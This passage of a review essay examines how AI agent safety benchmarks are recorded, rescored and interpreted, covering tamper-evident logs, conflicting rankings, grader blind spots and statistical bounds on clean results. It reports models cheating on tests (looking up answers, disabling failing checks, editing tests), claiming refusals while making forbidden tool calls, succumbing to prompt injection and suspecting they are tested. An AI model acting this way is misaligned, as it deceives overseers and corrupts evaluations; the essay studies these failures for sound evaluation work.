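Items above 64 kilobytes go into a separate folder. A crash appears in the record as a change of status, so it isn't lost when the program stops. The events file for the AgentDojo run that leaks Emma's security code would contain the calendar call, the planted text, the inbox search and the outgoing email.

The card also has a registry of reporting rules. For each published number, it lists the scoring program and its version, the configuration, and the parts of the record that the program reads. AgentDojo's utility and security functions would each have an entry.

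Every entry comes with a drops manifest, a list of what the score left out. It records the fields and rows the scoring program used, the runs it excluded and the details it merged. For example, the manifest for a success rate computed from the final state of the environment would list the order and timing of the actions as omitted. Software can produce part of this list by logging which fields the program opens. The author has to declare the rest, such as that the score can no longer show which action came first.

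Masters and colleagues built the format into ERGON, their open-source software for training agents, but any harness can write it. They have published 21 cards. Seventeen contain traces of the runs, and the other four contain only labels, submissions or partial logs. The experiments used cards made from other teams' existing data, so they don't show how much work it takes to record a card during an original study.

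Storage is a fairly small obstacle. The card for tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, takes up 180 megabytes for 1,980 runs, or about 91 kilobytes per run. The largest card with a published size, for the multi-agent benchmark MAESTRO, takes up about 4 megabytes per run. At that size, 100,000 runs would take up roughly 400 gigabytes. These figures exclude container images.

### New questions for stored runs

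In the first experiment, Masters and colleagues took four public releases and tried to answer questions about them without rerunning any models. One release came from the safety benchmark GAP. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models improper requests for protected data in six simulated fields of work, including pharmaceuticals, finance and law. Programs checked whether the model attempted a forbidden tool call and whether its final written answer refused the request. In one run, the model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols but also called tools to query and export the protected data.

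Of the 4,855 answers in the stored data whose text was labelled safe, 1,002 (20.6%) came with a forbidden tool call. Cartagena and Teixeira built the benchmark to measure this combination and report it by model and prompt, so Masters and colleagues are wrong to present it as something the original benchmark didn't measure. Under instructions that encouraged tool use, 79.3% of GPT-5.2's text refusals (211 of 266) came with a forbidden call, compared with 7.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rates in Cartagena and Teixeira's paper imply roughly 1,000 such cases in total. Only the pooled percentage is new, and it averages over models and prompts with very different rates.

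The stored data could still help explain the 1,002 cases. In a third of the planned runs, the harness blocked forbidden calls and notified the model. The grader reads the message the model writes after its last tool call, so some of the "refusals" may only repeat the harness's denial. Splitting the cases by whether the harness was blocking calls would test this. Reading the messages would be better, but the GAP card contains labels, not full transcripts.

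The whole GAP experiment cost about $120 in fees, so repeating it would be cheap while its models remain available, but a repeat would produce new answers rather than the original ones. Long agent runs have the same problem, and the cost of repeating them is also a serious obstacle.

The other three releases have little to do with safety. In MAESTRO, the median failed run used 78,523 tokens and the median successful run used 11,586. In logs from COPRA, a theorem-proving agent, all 44 one-step attempts succeeded, compared with 74 of the 864 longer ones. Masters and colleagues acknowledge that neither result shows that extra work causes failure. Agents take longer and fail more often on hard problems, and a proof search stops once it finds a proof. The fourth release covers 20 crossword puzzles that a model solved by searching through possible entries. Abandoning unpromising branches raised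 the average reward from 0.32 to 0.44 and cut the average number of distinct actions from about 49 to 29.

Masters and colleagues add, without giving a count, that most public agent releases keep only final outputs. Their list of unsuitable releases includes AgentDojo, even though its developers published the models' conversations. They give several possible reasons for excluding a release but don't say which applied to AgentDojo.

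### New rules for fixed outputs

The second experiment kept existing outputs fixed and changed the rule for scoring them:

| Benchmark | What changed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | How the software extracts and runs the answer | 0.6 |
| GPQA (science questions) | How the software extracts the answer | 1.0 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | Fixed rules or a language model as the grader | 4.2 |
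| SWE-bench Verified | Whether missing patches count as failures | 2.3 |
| tau-bench | Whether the grader checks the final database or the tool calls | 16.9 |
| MLE-Bench | Whether passing means beating the median competitor or winning gold | 20.9 |

MLE-Bench has the largest and least surprising difference. Its pass rate falls from 34.2% to 13.3% because winning a gold medal is harder than beating the median competitor, so the drop doesn't suggest that the grading is unreliable.

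The tau-bench result is more troubling because both rules are meant to establish whether the agent handled the customer's request correctly, yet the choice between them reverses the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A rule that compares tool calls with a reference solution may reject an agent that reached the right result through different calls. A rule that checks only the final database can miss an agent that looked up a confidential record, because reading a record doesn't change it. For a safety benchmark, missing a violation is usually more serious than rejecting a correct run.

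The SWE-bench case shows that the choice of denominator alone can change a comparison. Two public submissions used the same GPT-4o snapshot on the same 500 tasks, one with SWE-agent and the other with Agentless. The SWE-agent submission had no patch for 50 tasks, and the Agentless submission had none for 4. Agentless leads by 15.6 points if missing patches count as failures, and by 13.3 points if each submission is scored only on the tasks for which it has a patch.

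The paper doesn't print the number of solved tasks, but the two gaps nearly determine it. A lead of 15.6 points on 500 tasks is 78 tasks. If SWE-agent solved a tasks, then Agentless solved a + 78, and

(a + 78)/496 − a/450 = 0.133.

This gives a value for a of about 118, and anything from 116 to 120 fits once rounding is taken into account.

| Missing patches | SWE-agent | Agentless | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
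| Count as failures | 118 of 500 (23.6%) | 196 of 500 (39.2%) | 15.6 points |
| Left out | 118 of 450 (26.2%) | 196 of 496 (39.5%) | 13.3 points |

Leaving out missing patches raises SWE-agent's score by 2.6 points and Agentless's by 0.3. Whether to leave them out or count them as failures depends on why they are missing. An agent that gave up has failed the task, but a server crash is weak evidence about the agent. The 13.3-point gap is also hard to interpret, because the two percentages now cover different sets of tasks, and the 50 that SWE-agent never answered may have been unusually hard. Readers who knew why each patch was missing could decide for themselves how to score it.

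Masters and colleagues conclude that reporting rules matter more as tests become more complex. This is plausible, and scores on the short-answer tests did change the least. But the pattern is not yet well established, because the sample is small and includes only benchmarks with at least two existing rules, and the largest effect comes from a change in the definition of success.

### Whether a record can support the claim

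Even a complete list of an agent's actions may lack information needed to check a claim. For example, to check that a monitor caught an attack, a reader needs to know which monitor was running and what input it received. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a way to measure whether a record contains enough information to reconstruct the decision behind a claim.

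His software checks a record for twelve items, among them the exact model version, the tools and permissions, the raw messages, the identity of the grader, and errors and retries. An item scores 1 if it is present, 0.5 if it is partly present and 0 if it is missing. The average is the sufficiency score:

| Record | Present | Partial | Missing | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donated session with a coding agent | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.458 |
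| Web-research run with a grader's verdict | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.458 |
| Inspect log of a test with a mock model | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.667 |
| Hand-built example | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0.833 |

The two public records have the same score but are missing different items. The coding session doesn't identify a grader, while the web-research run does, but its record of messages and tool calls is incomplete. The list of missing items is therefore more useful than the average.

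The range from 0.458 to 0.833 can't be used to judge published safety benchmarks, because none of the four records comes from one. The people who donated the coding session never offered it as evidence of safety, and Solozobov built the highest-scoring example himself. He also chose the twelve items, and no one else has tested whether they are the right ones. Two of the items don't come from the record. The person running the software supplies the purpose of the test, and the software adds a statement of what the result can't support.

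Solozobov also asks whether anyone could replay a decision with one condition changed, such as a permission withdrawn. None of the records met the requirements, partly because the software never gives more than half marks for notes on how to replay a decision, so no record could have passed in full. The more informative finding is that neither the two public records nor the Inspect log identified the exact model version.

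Another of his checks tests whether a monitor scored every risky action. In an invented payments example, the record lists a monitor, but the monitor scored only one of three risky actions. The run fails the check because nobody can tell how the monitor would have scored the other two. Passing would show only that the monitor scored every risky action, not that its scores were right.

### Making raw results immutable

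Raw results are useful as evidence only if nobody can alter them unnoticed. Harnesses should write each event to storage as it happens, but some save only at the end. In mini-swe-agent, interrupting the program could bypass that save, so the affected runs were missing from the submission. The storage should also be append-only, meaning it accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. In a rollout card, a correction is a new entry, and a deletion leaves a marker.

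After the test, the team computes a digest of every file, lists the digests in a manifest, and prints the manifest's own digest in the paper. If someone later changes even one character in a trajectory, that file's digest no longer matches the manifest. If they also update the manifest, its digest no longer matches the one in the paper. Without the printed digest, a team that controls both the files and the manifest could replace both undetected.

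The files also need to be stored somewhere that will outlast the project's website. Research repositories such as Zenodo give each deposit a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent reference that keeps working if the web address changes. Solozobov deposited his scoring software on Zenodo. For the public records he scored, he published the dataset revision and a SHA-256 digest, so anyone who downloads them can check that they have the same files.

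Scores belong in separate files, each listing the grader's version and the digest of the raw results. If the grader has a bug, the team adds a new score file and keeps the old one. If the team stored scores in the trajectories, every correction would change the trajectories' digests, and a reader couldn't easily tell a new score from an altered run.

These measures protect a record after the harness has written it, but they can't make it accurate. The disguised tool calls in the July 2026 incident would have had valid digests. The measures also don't stop a team from running a test five times and depositing only the most favourable set. Masters and colleagues acknowledge that rollout cards don't prevent selective reporting. A harness can make this harder by registering each run with an outside server before the first model call, so that an unpublished run leaves a gap in the numbering. A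 team could still run the test privately with another copy of the harness.

### Searching old transcripts for cheating

Old runs can also reveal problems that nobody was looking for at the time. In late 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used a language model to search transcripts of its earlier agent tests for cheating. People then checked every reported case of successful cheating.

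On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges in which the agent has to find a secret string, the search found three cases where GPT-5 solved a challenge by looking up the answer online and one where o3 did. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice found a newer version of the code that already contained the fix. In five other tasks, o4-mini passed the tests without properly fixing the problem, in one case by disabling the failing check.

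CAISI found a different problem on CVE-Bench, where agents have to exploit a specific weakness in a server. GPT-4o was supposed to send a specially formed request that would trap the server in an endless loop. Instead, it sent a continuous stream of random data until the server stopped responding. The automatic grader recorded a success because the server was down. Five models bypassed the intended weakness in at least one task.

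Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model tested on Cybench tried to guess at least one secret string, and none succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, several models edited the tests, which had no effect because the harness restores them before grading. A success rate leaves out these attempts, which a safety evaluator may want to know about.

The counts can't be used to rank the models, because the old tests covered different models with different numbers of attempts. CAISI also warns that its search may have missed cases. Even so, the exercise corrected old results without new runs. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends such reviews more generally, since they can also expose faults in tools, tasks and connections to models. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that UK AISI increasingly adds transcript analysis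 to its success rates.

### Releasing runs without giving away the test

The strongest objection to publishing trajectories is that they can reveal the answers to agents tested later. In the Cybench cases, GPT-5 found the answers in write-ups that people had posted after the original competitions. An agent with internet access could find a successful trajectory and use it the same way. Developers might also train on it, deliberately or not.

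Gated access reduces this risk. Requiring registration or an agreement keeps the runs away from search engines and casual downloaders, while approved researchers can still score the complete record. But the team or its host then decides who may check the work, and one careless user can leak the files. Gating also hinders surveys of the field. Masters and colleagues had to leave two collections out of their audit because access was gated. Once the team retires a benchmark's tasks, it has little reason to keep the answers secret and can publish the runs in full.

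Private data are easiest to handle before the test begins. GAP's tools return invented records, so its runs expose nobody's private data. If a test uses real data, the team has to redact the full trajectories, not just the visible answers. Cartagena and Teixeira found runs in which GPT-5.2 wrote "[REDACTED]" in its answer but put the actual values, such as social security numbers, into its tool calls.

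Removing the contents of all tool calls would prevent rescoring in two of GAP's six domains, where the grader needs those contents to distinguish a permitted query from a forbidden one. Declaring the redaction lets readers see what is missing and why, but they still can't repeat a score that depended on the missing content. Replacing each real value with a consistent invented value throughout a trajectory preserves more of the evidence, provided that the grader needs only to recognise the value, not know what it was.

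Hazardous content is harder to redact without losing evidence. A transcript of a successful cyberattack may contain a working exploit, and without the exploit a reader can't confirm that the attack worked. An outside reviewer with access to the full files can check more than readers of a redacted version can. Readers then depend on the reviewer's judgement, so the reviewer should at least publish how many runs they checked and how often they disagreed with the original grader.

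A team that can't release its runs can still publish their digest. An auditor who later receives the files can use the digest to check whether they have changed since the paper came out. The digest alone doesn't let outsiders check the score, and the team still has no obligation to give anyone access to the files. A digest can also reveal what a file contains. If a file contains only the word "harmful" or "harmless", anyone can compute the digest of both words and see which one matches. The team can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before computing the digest and keeping the string for the auditor.

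## Whether agent safety benchmarks measure safety

Complete raw results and a printed digest let a reader confirm that nobody altered the runs and that the score follows from them. A claim based on the score can still be false, because the benchmark may measure something other than what its name suggests. For example, a program that labels every record "unsafe" gets the same R-Judge score on every run, and that score is higher than several real models' scores.

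Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could use one safety benchmark in place of another. They reran four benchmarks with the official code and scorers on models from 2024 and 2025: InjecAgent on 22 models, R-Judge on 21, AgentHarm on 19 and part of AgentDojo on only five.

### The "always unsafe" answer

R-Judge, where the model only labels stored records, uses F1 as its headline score. F1 combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). Of the 571 records in the current release, 301 are unsafe, or 52.7%. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so

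F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690.

Five of the 21 models scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all of them could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some degree. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the harmless records, the highest share of any model, but its F1 was only 0.702 because it caught just over half of the unsafe ones. F1 gives no direct credit for recognising a harmless record. Statisticians have long known this, as Wang and colleagues point out, but a reader comparing R-Judge scores would need the recognition rates for both safe and unsafe records to notice it. Balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, is 0.5 for a model that always gives the same answer, the same as for guessing.

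A model that judges records well may still act badly. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate software through a screen on pairs of nearly identical tasks, one harmful and one harmless. When asked whether to stop, models with reasoning switched on said yes for 90–97% of the harmful tasks and 9–15% of the harmless ones. But when they acted on the same pages themselves, they carried out 18–51% of the harms, and they had answered "stop" to 81–89% of these. A judging test also shows the model the whole record at once, whereas an acting agent sees it one screen at a time. When confirming an action, agents recognised the problem in 29–45% of harmful tasks if the key fact was on the current screen, but in only 2–14% if they had read it several screens earlier.

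### Different rankings of the same models

Eighteen models have usable scores on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm. Six of them show how much the rankings differ (higher is safer in every column):

| Model | R-Judge: share of harmless records recognised | InjecAgent: share of attacks resisted | AgentHarm: safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
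| Nova-Lite | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has the best AgentHarm score of all 18 models and recognises the fewest harmless records on R-Judge. AgentHarm's safety score is 1 minus the average share of each harmful task that the agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Nobody has measured how much of Llama's 0.89 score comes from failed attempts, but the model has trouble using tools. On InjecAgent, only 116 of its 300 outputs were valid. Its resistance to attacks is 32% among valid outputs, 12% if invalid outputs count as successful attacks, and 74% if they count as safe.

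Wang and colleagues compared the rankings using Spearman's ρ, which is +1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. To see how much each result depends on a single developer's models, they left out one developer at a time:

| Pair of scores | Models | ρ | Range when one developer is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge and InjecAgent | 21 | +0.30 | +0.03 to +0.48 |
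| R-Judge and AgentHarm | 18 | +0.02 | −0.22 to +0.39 |
| InjecAgent and AgentHarm | 19 | −0.33 | −0.51 to −0.23 |

Across the first seven models in the study, the correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm scores was −0.64, which suggested that models good at recognising harmless behaviour were worse at refusing harmful tasks. The pattern disappeared when the panel grew to 18 models. Wang and colleagues then drew random groups of seven from the 18, and a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. If a benchmark paper reports such a trade-off after testing only seven models, the result may therefore be due to chance in which models were selected.

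Chance in the choice of test items probably doesn't explain why the benchmarks disagree, because resampling the items barely changed each benchmark's ranking of the models. A developer who switches from one benchmark's score to another's may therefore choose a different model.

The twelve-model comparison by Li and colleagues also gives no support to a single overall safety ranking. It used AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules under pressure to meet a target. Kendall's W was 0.10, below the average of 0.25 expected from four unrelated rankings (p = 0.94). This corresponds to an average correlation of about −0.2 between pairs of benchmarks, but twelve models are too few to show that the benchmarks really rank models in opposite orders. The two studies share three benchmarks, so they are only partly independent.

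### What remains after adjusting for capability

A safety score could also be measuring general ability rather than safety. To test this, Wang and colleagues gave the models 500 questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond, and combined the two results into a capability score. On R-Judge, balanced accuracy correlated with MMLU at +0.71, but the share of harmless records recognised correlated at only +0.16. Two teams with the same R-Judge runs could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the benchmark measures capability, depending on which metric they used.

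The study then compared the benchmarks with three outside tests: success on 40 retail tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service test tau-bench; avoiding blackmail and leaks in 100 decisions in fictional scenarios; and refusing 50 forbidden requests under three jailbreak texts. More capable models did better at the retail tasks (ρ = +0.60) but avoided blackmail and leaks less often (ρ = −0.44). Capability had almost no relation to jailbreak resistance (ρ = +0.08). With 40 models instead of 21, the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks weakened from −0.44 to −0.16, but the data are too noisy to establish whether the relation really changed.

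To adjust for capability, the researchers ranked the models on each pair of tests, removed the part of each ranking that the capability score predicted, and correlated what was left. The brackets give 95% intervals from resampling the developers:

| Safety score | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge (harmless records recognised) | −0.09 (−0.62 to +0.41) | +0.37 (−0.16 to +0.74) | −0.11 (−0.73 to +0.56) |
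| InjecAgent | +0.16 (−0.28 to +0.62) | +0.28 (−0.30 to +0.57) | +0.21 (−0.36 to +0.67) |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 (−0.79 to +0.23) | +0.13 (−0.39 to +0.59) | +0.72 (+0.17 to +0.97) |

Only the correlation between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance has an interval that excludes zero. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so their agreement is evidence that AgentHarm measures such compliance, but it is little evidence about safety in general. Even this result depends on what two models with no usable AgentHarm score would have scored. If both had scored 0.90, the interval would include zero, running from −0.22 to +0.90.

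The other eight correlations could still reflect real relationships, because with 18 models the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.62 or stronger. MMLU and GPQA test knowledge but not planning or tool use, so a better measure of an agent's ability might change the adjusted results. Wang and colleagues ran each model once per benchmark and planned later stages after seeing earlier results, and they describe all their analyses as exploratory. The study therefore only partly answers the title's question. General knowledge does not consistently predict safe behaviour on this panel, but the study cannot separate safety from everything else that makes an agent capable.

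### A claim for each result

The paper's appendix lists each main result with the models behind it, the source of uncertainty and the claim it supports. In shortened form, five of its entries are:

| Result | Models | Uncertainty | Supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Always unsafe" beats five models on R-Judge | 21 | None from sampling, because the baseline follows from a formula | F1 alone doesn't show that a model can tell safe from unsafe records |
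| Three benchmarks rank models differently | 18 | Resampling of test items | The scores can't replace one another as a single ranking |
| Safety scores show no link to task success | 19–20 | Wide intervals | The study detected no link, which is not evidence that none exists |
| AgentHarm agrees with the jailbreak test | 19 | Interval includes zero under favourable assumptions about missing models | The tests agree on harmful compliance, among models that completed the tool-using test |
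| AgentDojo comparison | 5 | Too few models | Inconclusive |

The last column states the strongest claim each result supports. This is especially useful for weak results, which authors often omit or leave readers to judge. A developer can see at once that the AgentDojo comparison is inconclusive. However, the table doesn't make the runs reproducible. Others can repeat the analysis from stored logs, but Wang and colleagues warn that new runs would depend on provider endpoints and routing that nobody can fully hold constant.

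### What 40 benchmarks have in common

Most agent safety benchmarks share design choices that limit what their results can show. Of the 40 in Li and colleagues' catalogue, 34 place the agent in a sandbox with imitation or restricted tools. Four use containers with real software, one uses a language model to imitate the tools, and one, the web-agent benchmark WASP, runs on live systems. Twenty-six give the agent a fixed, limited set of tools. Six test the agent's own tendencies, such as scheming or resisting shutdown, while most of the rest focus on harmful requests, attacks and other outside pressures.

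Twenty-four of the 40 benchmarks measure only unsafe behaviour. An agent can get a perfect score on these by refusing everything or by being too weak to do anything. Twelve report usefulness separately, three combine it with safety in one score, and one tests for excessive refusal. WASP calls the current protection of web agents "security by incompetence" because attackers made partial progress in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often couldn't finish what the attacker wanted.

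Li and colleagues report that more realistic environments consistently produce higher rates of unsafe behaviour. However, they compared published results from benchmarks that also differed in tasks and models, so the effect of realism alone remains unclear. Some of their classifications are also debatable. For example, they place AgentDojo among the benchmarks with real tools in containers, although its office, inbox and calendar are simulated.

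### Rules that nobody told the agent

A score for unsafe behaviour presupposes a rule about what the agent should have done. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, looked for such rules in 80 agent safety and security benchmarks published up to March 2026:

| What the benchmark tells the agent | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Nothing about safety or security | 49 |
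| A general goal, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining it | 19 |
| Rules that someone could check against the agent's actions | 7 |
| Unclear | 5 |

One of the checkable rules forbids an airline agent from helping with a cancellation once the customer has flown any part of the trip. Five of the seven benchmarks with such rules apply them to every task, and all five test agents with a narrow job, mostly customer service. When the rule is explicit, the violation rate has a clear meaning. For example, Hong and colleagues found that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 in τ²-bench cut the share of runs that broke a rule from 52% to 20%.

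AgentHarm, one of the 49, expects the agent to refuse to order a forged passport but never tells it that safety takes priority over the user's request. This design can be sensible, because a developer may want to know how a model behaves without a warning, and AgentHarm's graders do have written criteria. The published claim should then include the condition "without safety instructions".

Unstated rules are a bigger problem when reasonable people disagree about them. MobileSafetyBench requires an agent to ask permission every time before sharing private information, while MPCI requires it to judge when sharing is appropriate. An agent that follows one benchmark's rule can fail the other. CRMArenaPro, a test of agents for sales and customer data, contradicts itself. One task requires the agent to refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a sales lead qualifies, and another requires it to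 answer almost the same question.

The review searched only one preprint server, so it may have missed some benchmarks. When Hong and colleagues sampled papers from six major conferences, they found between 71% and 78% of them on that server. A language model did part of the review's initial screening, and it agreed well with a human on a sample of 100 papers. The count is so lopsided that neither weakness is likely to reverse it.

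### How much the grader can see

Even with an explicit rule, a grader can judge only the evidence it receives. *REDAgentBench* (Chen et al., 2026) measures how much this matters in 1,661 attack cases across simulated email, banking, browser, workspace and file services, with six models and three harnesses. According to a summary on Daniel Vaughan's blog about Codex, the attacks succeeded in 65.69% of cases on average. Graders that read only the transcript reported harm rates 7.73 to 11.72 percentage points lower than graders that checked the state of the services. If the true rate was near the average, the transcript-only graders missed between about one in eight and one in six of the harmful runs.

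A transcript can also make a harmless run look harmful. *GreyZone* (2026) points out that an agent's claim to have disclosed private data doesn't establish a leak. The grader needs evidence that the data reached someone who shouldn't have it. A grader can also miss harm that the written definition of a successful attack doesn't cover. In *AgentRedBench* (2026), a judge model compares the run with a description such as "the agent sends an email to attacker@example.com". If the agent posts the same data on a public page instead, the run doesn't match the description and may count as safe.

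The blog's harness comparison for *REDAgentBench* leaves one denominator unclear. With the same Qwen-plus model, the agent did harm in 1,014 cases under Codex (61.1%) and 1,162 under Hermes (69.9%). For OpenClaw, the summary gives 1,001 cases and 66.6%, but 1,001 of 1,661 is 60.3%. Either one of the figures is wrong or the percentage excludes about 160 runs. OpenClaw has the lowest rate of the three harnesses if 60.3% is correct, and the second-lowest if 66.6% is.

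In 17.92% of harmful runs in REDAgentBench, the agent had stated the relevant constraint before breaking it. Inserting a reminder of the specific policy into replayed cases prevented 368 of 434 harmful actions, while irrelevant neutral text had no meaningful effect. A benchmark without stated rules may therefore report a much higher rate of harm than the same model would have in a product that gives such reminders.

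### Statements of what a result does not show

These findings lead to six limits that a safety report should address beside its score. The model sentences below assume a test of 500 runs, 20 of them harmful:

| Limit | Model sentence |
|---|---|
| Other harnesses | "We ran the model in one harness, at the commit given above; other tools, prompts or memory settings could raise or lower the rate." |
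| Other attackers | "The attacker used one text, written before the test, so the result gives no rate for an attacker who adapts to the agent." |
| Real deployment | "The agent worked in a sandbox with invented users and data; the rate is not a forecast of incidents in actual use." |
| Harms the grader cannot see | "The grader compared the database before and after each run, so it could not detect confidential records that the agent read without changing." |
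| Failure at the task | "In the 480 runs without harm, the agent finished safely in 150, refused in 210 and broke down or ran out of steps in 120; those 120 are not evidence of safe behaviour." |
| Recognition of the test | "In 14 of 500 runs the agent wrote that it might be in a test; we do not know whether it suspected this in the others." |

The sentences need details from the actual test. "Results may not generalise" is true of every benchmark, so it doesn't help the reader identify which change to worry about. A team that has tested several harnesses or an adaptive attacker can replace the corresponding sentence with the range of results it found. The sentence about the attacker needs particular care because published attacks vary widely in strength. In Li and colleagues' survey, GPT-4's failure rate on InjecAgent rises from 24% to 47% when the attack text is more forceful.

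For the runs without harm, *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) offers a useful way of counting. The benchmark tests agents with risky third-party add-ons and sorts each run into one of five outcomes:

- the agent causes the harm without noticing the risk
- it notices the risk and causes the harm anyway
- it blocks the risk but abandons the user's task
- it blocks the risk, warns the user and finishes the task safely
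- it finishes safely without a warning

An attack success rate combines the last three, although a customer would value them very differently. The list has no category for an agent that breaks down before reaching the risk. A team should add one, and should list separately the runs in which the attack never reached the agent. As *GreyZone* notes, a delivery failure or a timeout doesn't show that the agent resisted.

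Refusals also need to be checked against actions, because GAP recorded forbidden tool calls alongside polite refusals. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea (Singapore AISI and Korea AISI, 2026) found similar mismatches between words and actions when they tested three agents on data handling. No agent was fully correct and fully safe in every scenario. Successful runs often included a data-handling failure, such as opening unnecessary files or sending information to the wrong person, so the institutes recommend measuring capability and safe data handling separately.

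The same joint test found agents behaving as if they knew they were in a simulation. This is the hardest limit to measure because an agent can suspect a test without mentioning it in writing. Written reasoning is unreliable evidence even of whether agents notice ordinary risks. In *SEAM*, two specialised computer-use agents almost never mentioned the harm in their reasoning while they acted. Counting remarks about being tested therefore probably underestimates how often agents suspect a test. Teams can get somewhat better evidence by making the same tasks more realistic and measuring whether the rate of harm changes, though a stable rate might only mean that the agent recognised both versions as tests.

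## How much a clean result can prove

Stating a benchmark's limits carefully does not settle how much a null result proves. An agent that did no harm in 520 trials may be harmless, or it may do harm once in a thousand trials and have avoided it here by chance. The July preprint *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates which claims such a result supports. It concerns red-team evaluations, in which testers try to make a model produce something harmful. Most of its examples are sets of prompts for chat models, but the formulas apply to any test that counts harmful outcomes.

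### The upper bound

If a model has a probability p of doing harm in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A test with 520 trials would therefore come out clean only 0.5% of the time at a harm rate of 1%, but 59% of the time at a rate of 0.1%.

The 95% upper bound is the harm rate at which a clean result has a chance of exactly 5%:

(1 − p)⁵²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/520) ≈ 0.0057.

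AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Zero harms in 520 trials support the claim that the harm rate is at most 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives almost the same figure. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, so a clean result on it gives a bound of 0.14%.

This bound comes from the Clopper-Pearson interval, the standard exact interval for a proportion, when no harm is observed. A report should state whether its bound is one-sided, as here, or the upper end of a two-sided interval, which would be 0.71%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the interval's lower end often stays at zero when harm is rare, so a clean result can't show whether a model is harmless or just rarely does harm.

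The bound also covers only harms the grader detects. If a grader catches five out of six harmful runs, and 520 trials produce no detected harms, the upper bound on the actual rate is 0.69% rather than 0.57%.

### From two hypotheses to a sample size

To measure how far a clean result should change a reader's mind, Kaur compares two hypotheses. Under H₁, elevated risk, the model does harm at rate p. Under H₀, acceptable risk, it does harm at the lower rate rp. Kaur usually sets r to 0.5, because safety reports most often claim a reduction by half. The likelihood ratio is the chance of the result under H₁ divided by its chance under H₀. For zero harms in n trials, it is

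Λ₀ = ((1 − p) / (1 − rp))ⁿ.

The reader's new odds of elevated risk are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 cuts them to a tenth.

The required sample size follows in three steps. Suppose the team wants a ratio no higher than some threshold τ. Taking logarithms of Λ₀ ≤ τ gives

n × ln((1 − p) / (1 − rp)) ≤ ln τ.

Both logarithms are negative, so dividing by the one on the left reverses the inequality:

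n ≥ ln τ / ln((1 − p) / (1 − rp)).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and the requirement simplifies to

n ≈ −ln τ / (p(1 − r)).

For a tenfold shift, τ is 0.1 and −ln τ is 2.303. With p = 0.01 and r = 0.5, the approximation gives 461 trials and the exact formula gives 458. If the harm rate is a hundred times lower, at 1 in 10,000, the same shift takes 46,049 trials, about a hundred times as many.

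Evaluators can set the threshold τ according to how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds of elevated risk before the test are O, then τ = 1/(L × O). With even odds and L = 100, τ is 0.01, and the test needs 915 clean trials at a harm rate of 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

Even with these sample sizes, an acceptable model may be unlikely to pass. In 458 trials, a model with a harm rate of 1% has a 1% chance of a clean result, and a model with an acceptable rate of 0.5% has a 10% chance. The ratio is one to ten, as intended, but nine out of ten models with the acceptable rate would do harm at least once. A team that plans only for a clean result will usually have to report something else. The likelihood ratio can also be used when harms occur, and with r = 0.5 each observed harm roughly doubles it. In 520 trials at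 p = 1%, the ratio is 0.07 with no harms, 0.59 with three and 1.19 with four, so four harms barely distinguish the two hypotheses.

The evidential ceiling is the most that a single result can shift belief under a fixed testing budget. Kaur measures it in bits, where one bit is a factor of two in the odds, and defines separate ceilings for evidence of acceptable risk, which is strongest when no trial is harmful, and evidence of elevated risk, which is strongest when every trial is. With 520 trials and harm rates of 0.1% for elevated risk and 0.05% for acceptable risk, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, so the ceiling on evidence for acceptable risk is only 0.375 bits. Averaging or relabelling the recorded outcomes can't raise the ceiling, but a more sensitive grader can, because it changes which events count as harm and so changes the harm rate.

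### A clean result compared with one observed harm

One harm in n trials has a likelihood ratio of

Λ₁ = (1/r) × ((1 − p) / (1 − rp))ⁿ⁻¹.

For 520 trials and r = 0.5, the two results change the odds of elevated risk as follows:

| Elevated harm rate (p) | No harm observed | One harm observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | divided by 13.7 | divided by 6.8 |
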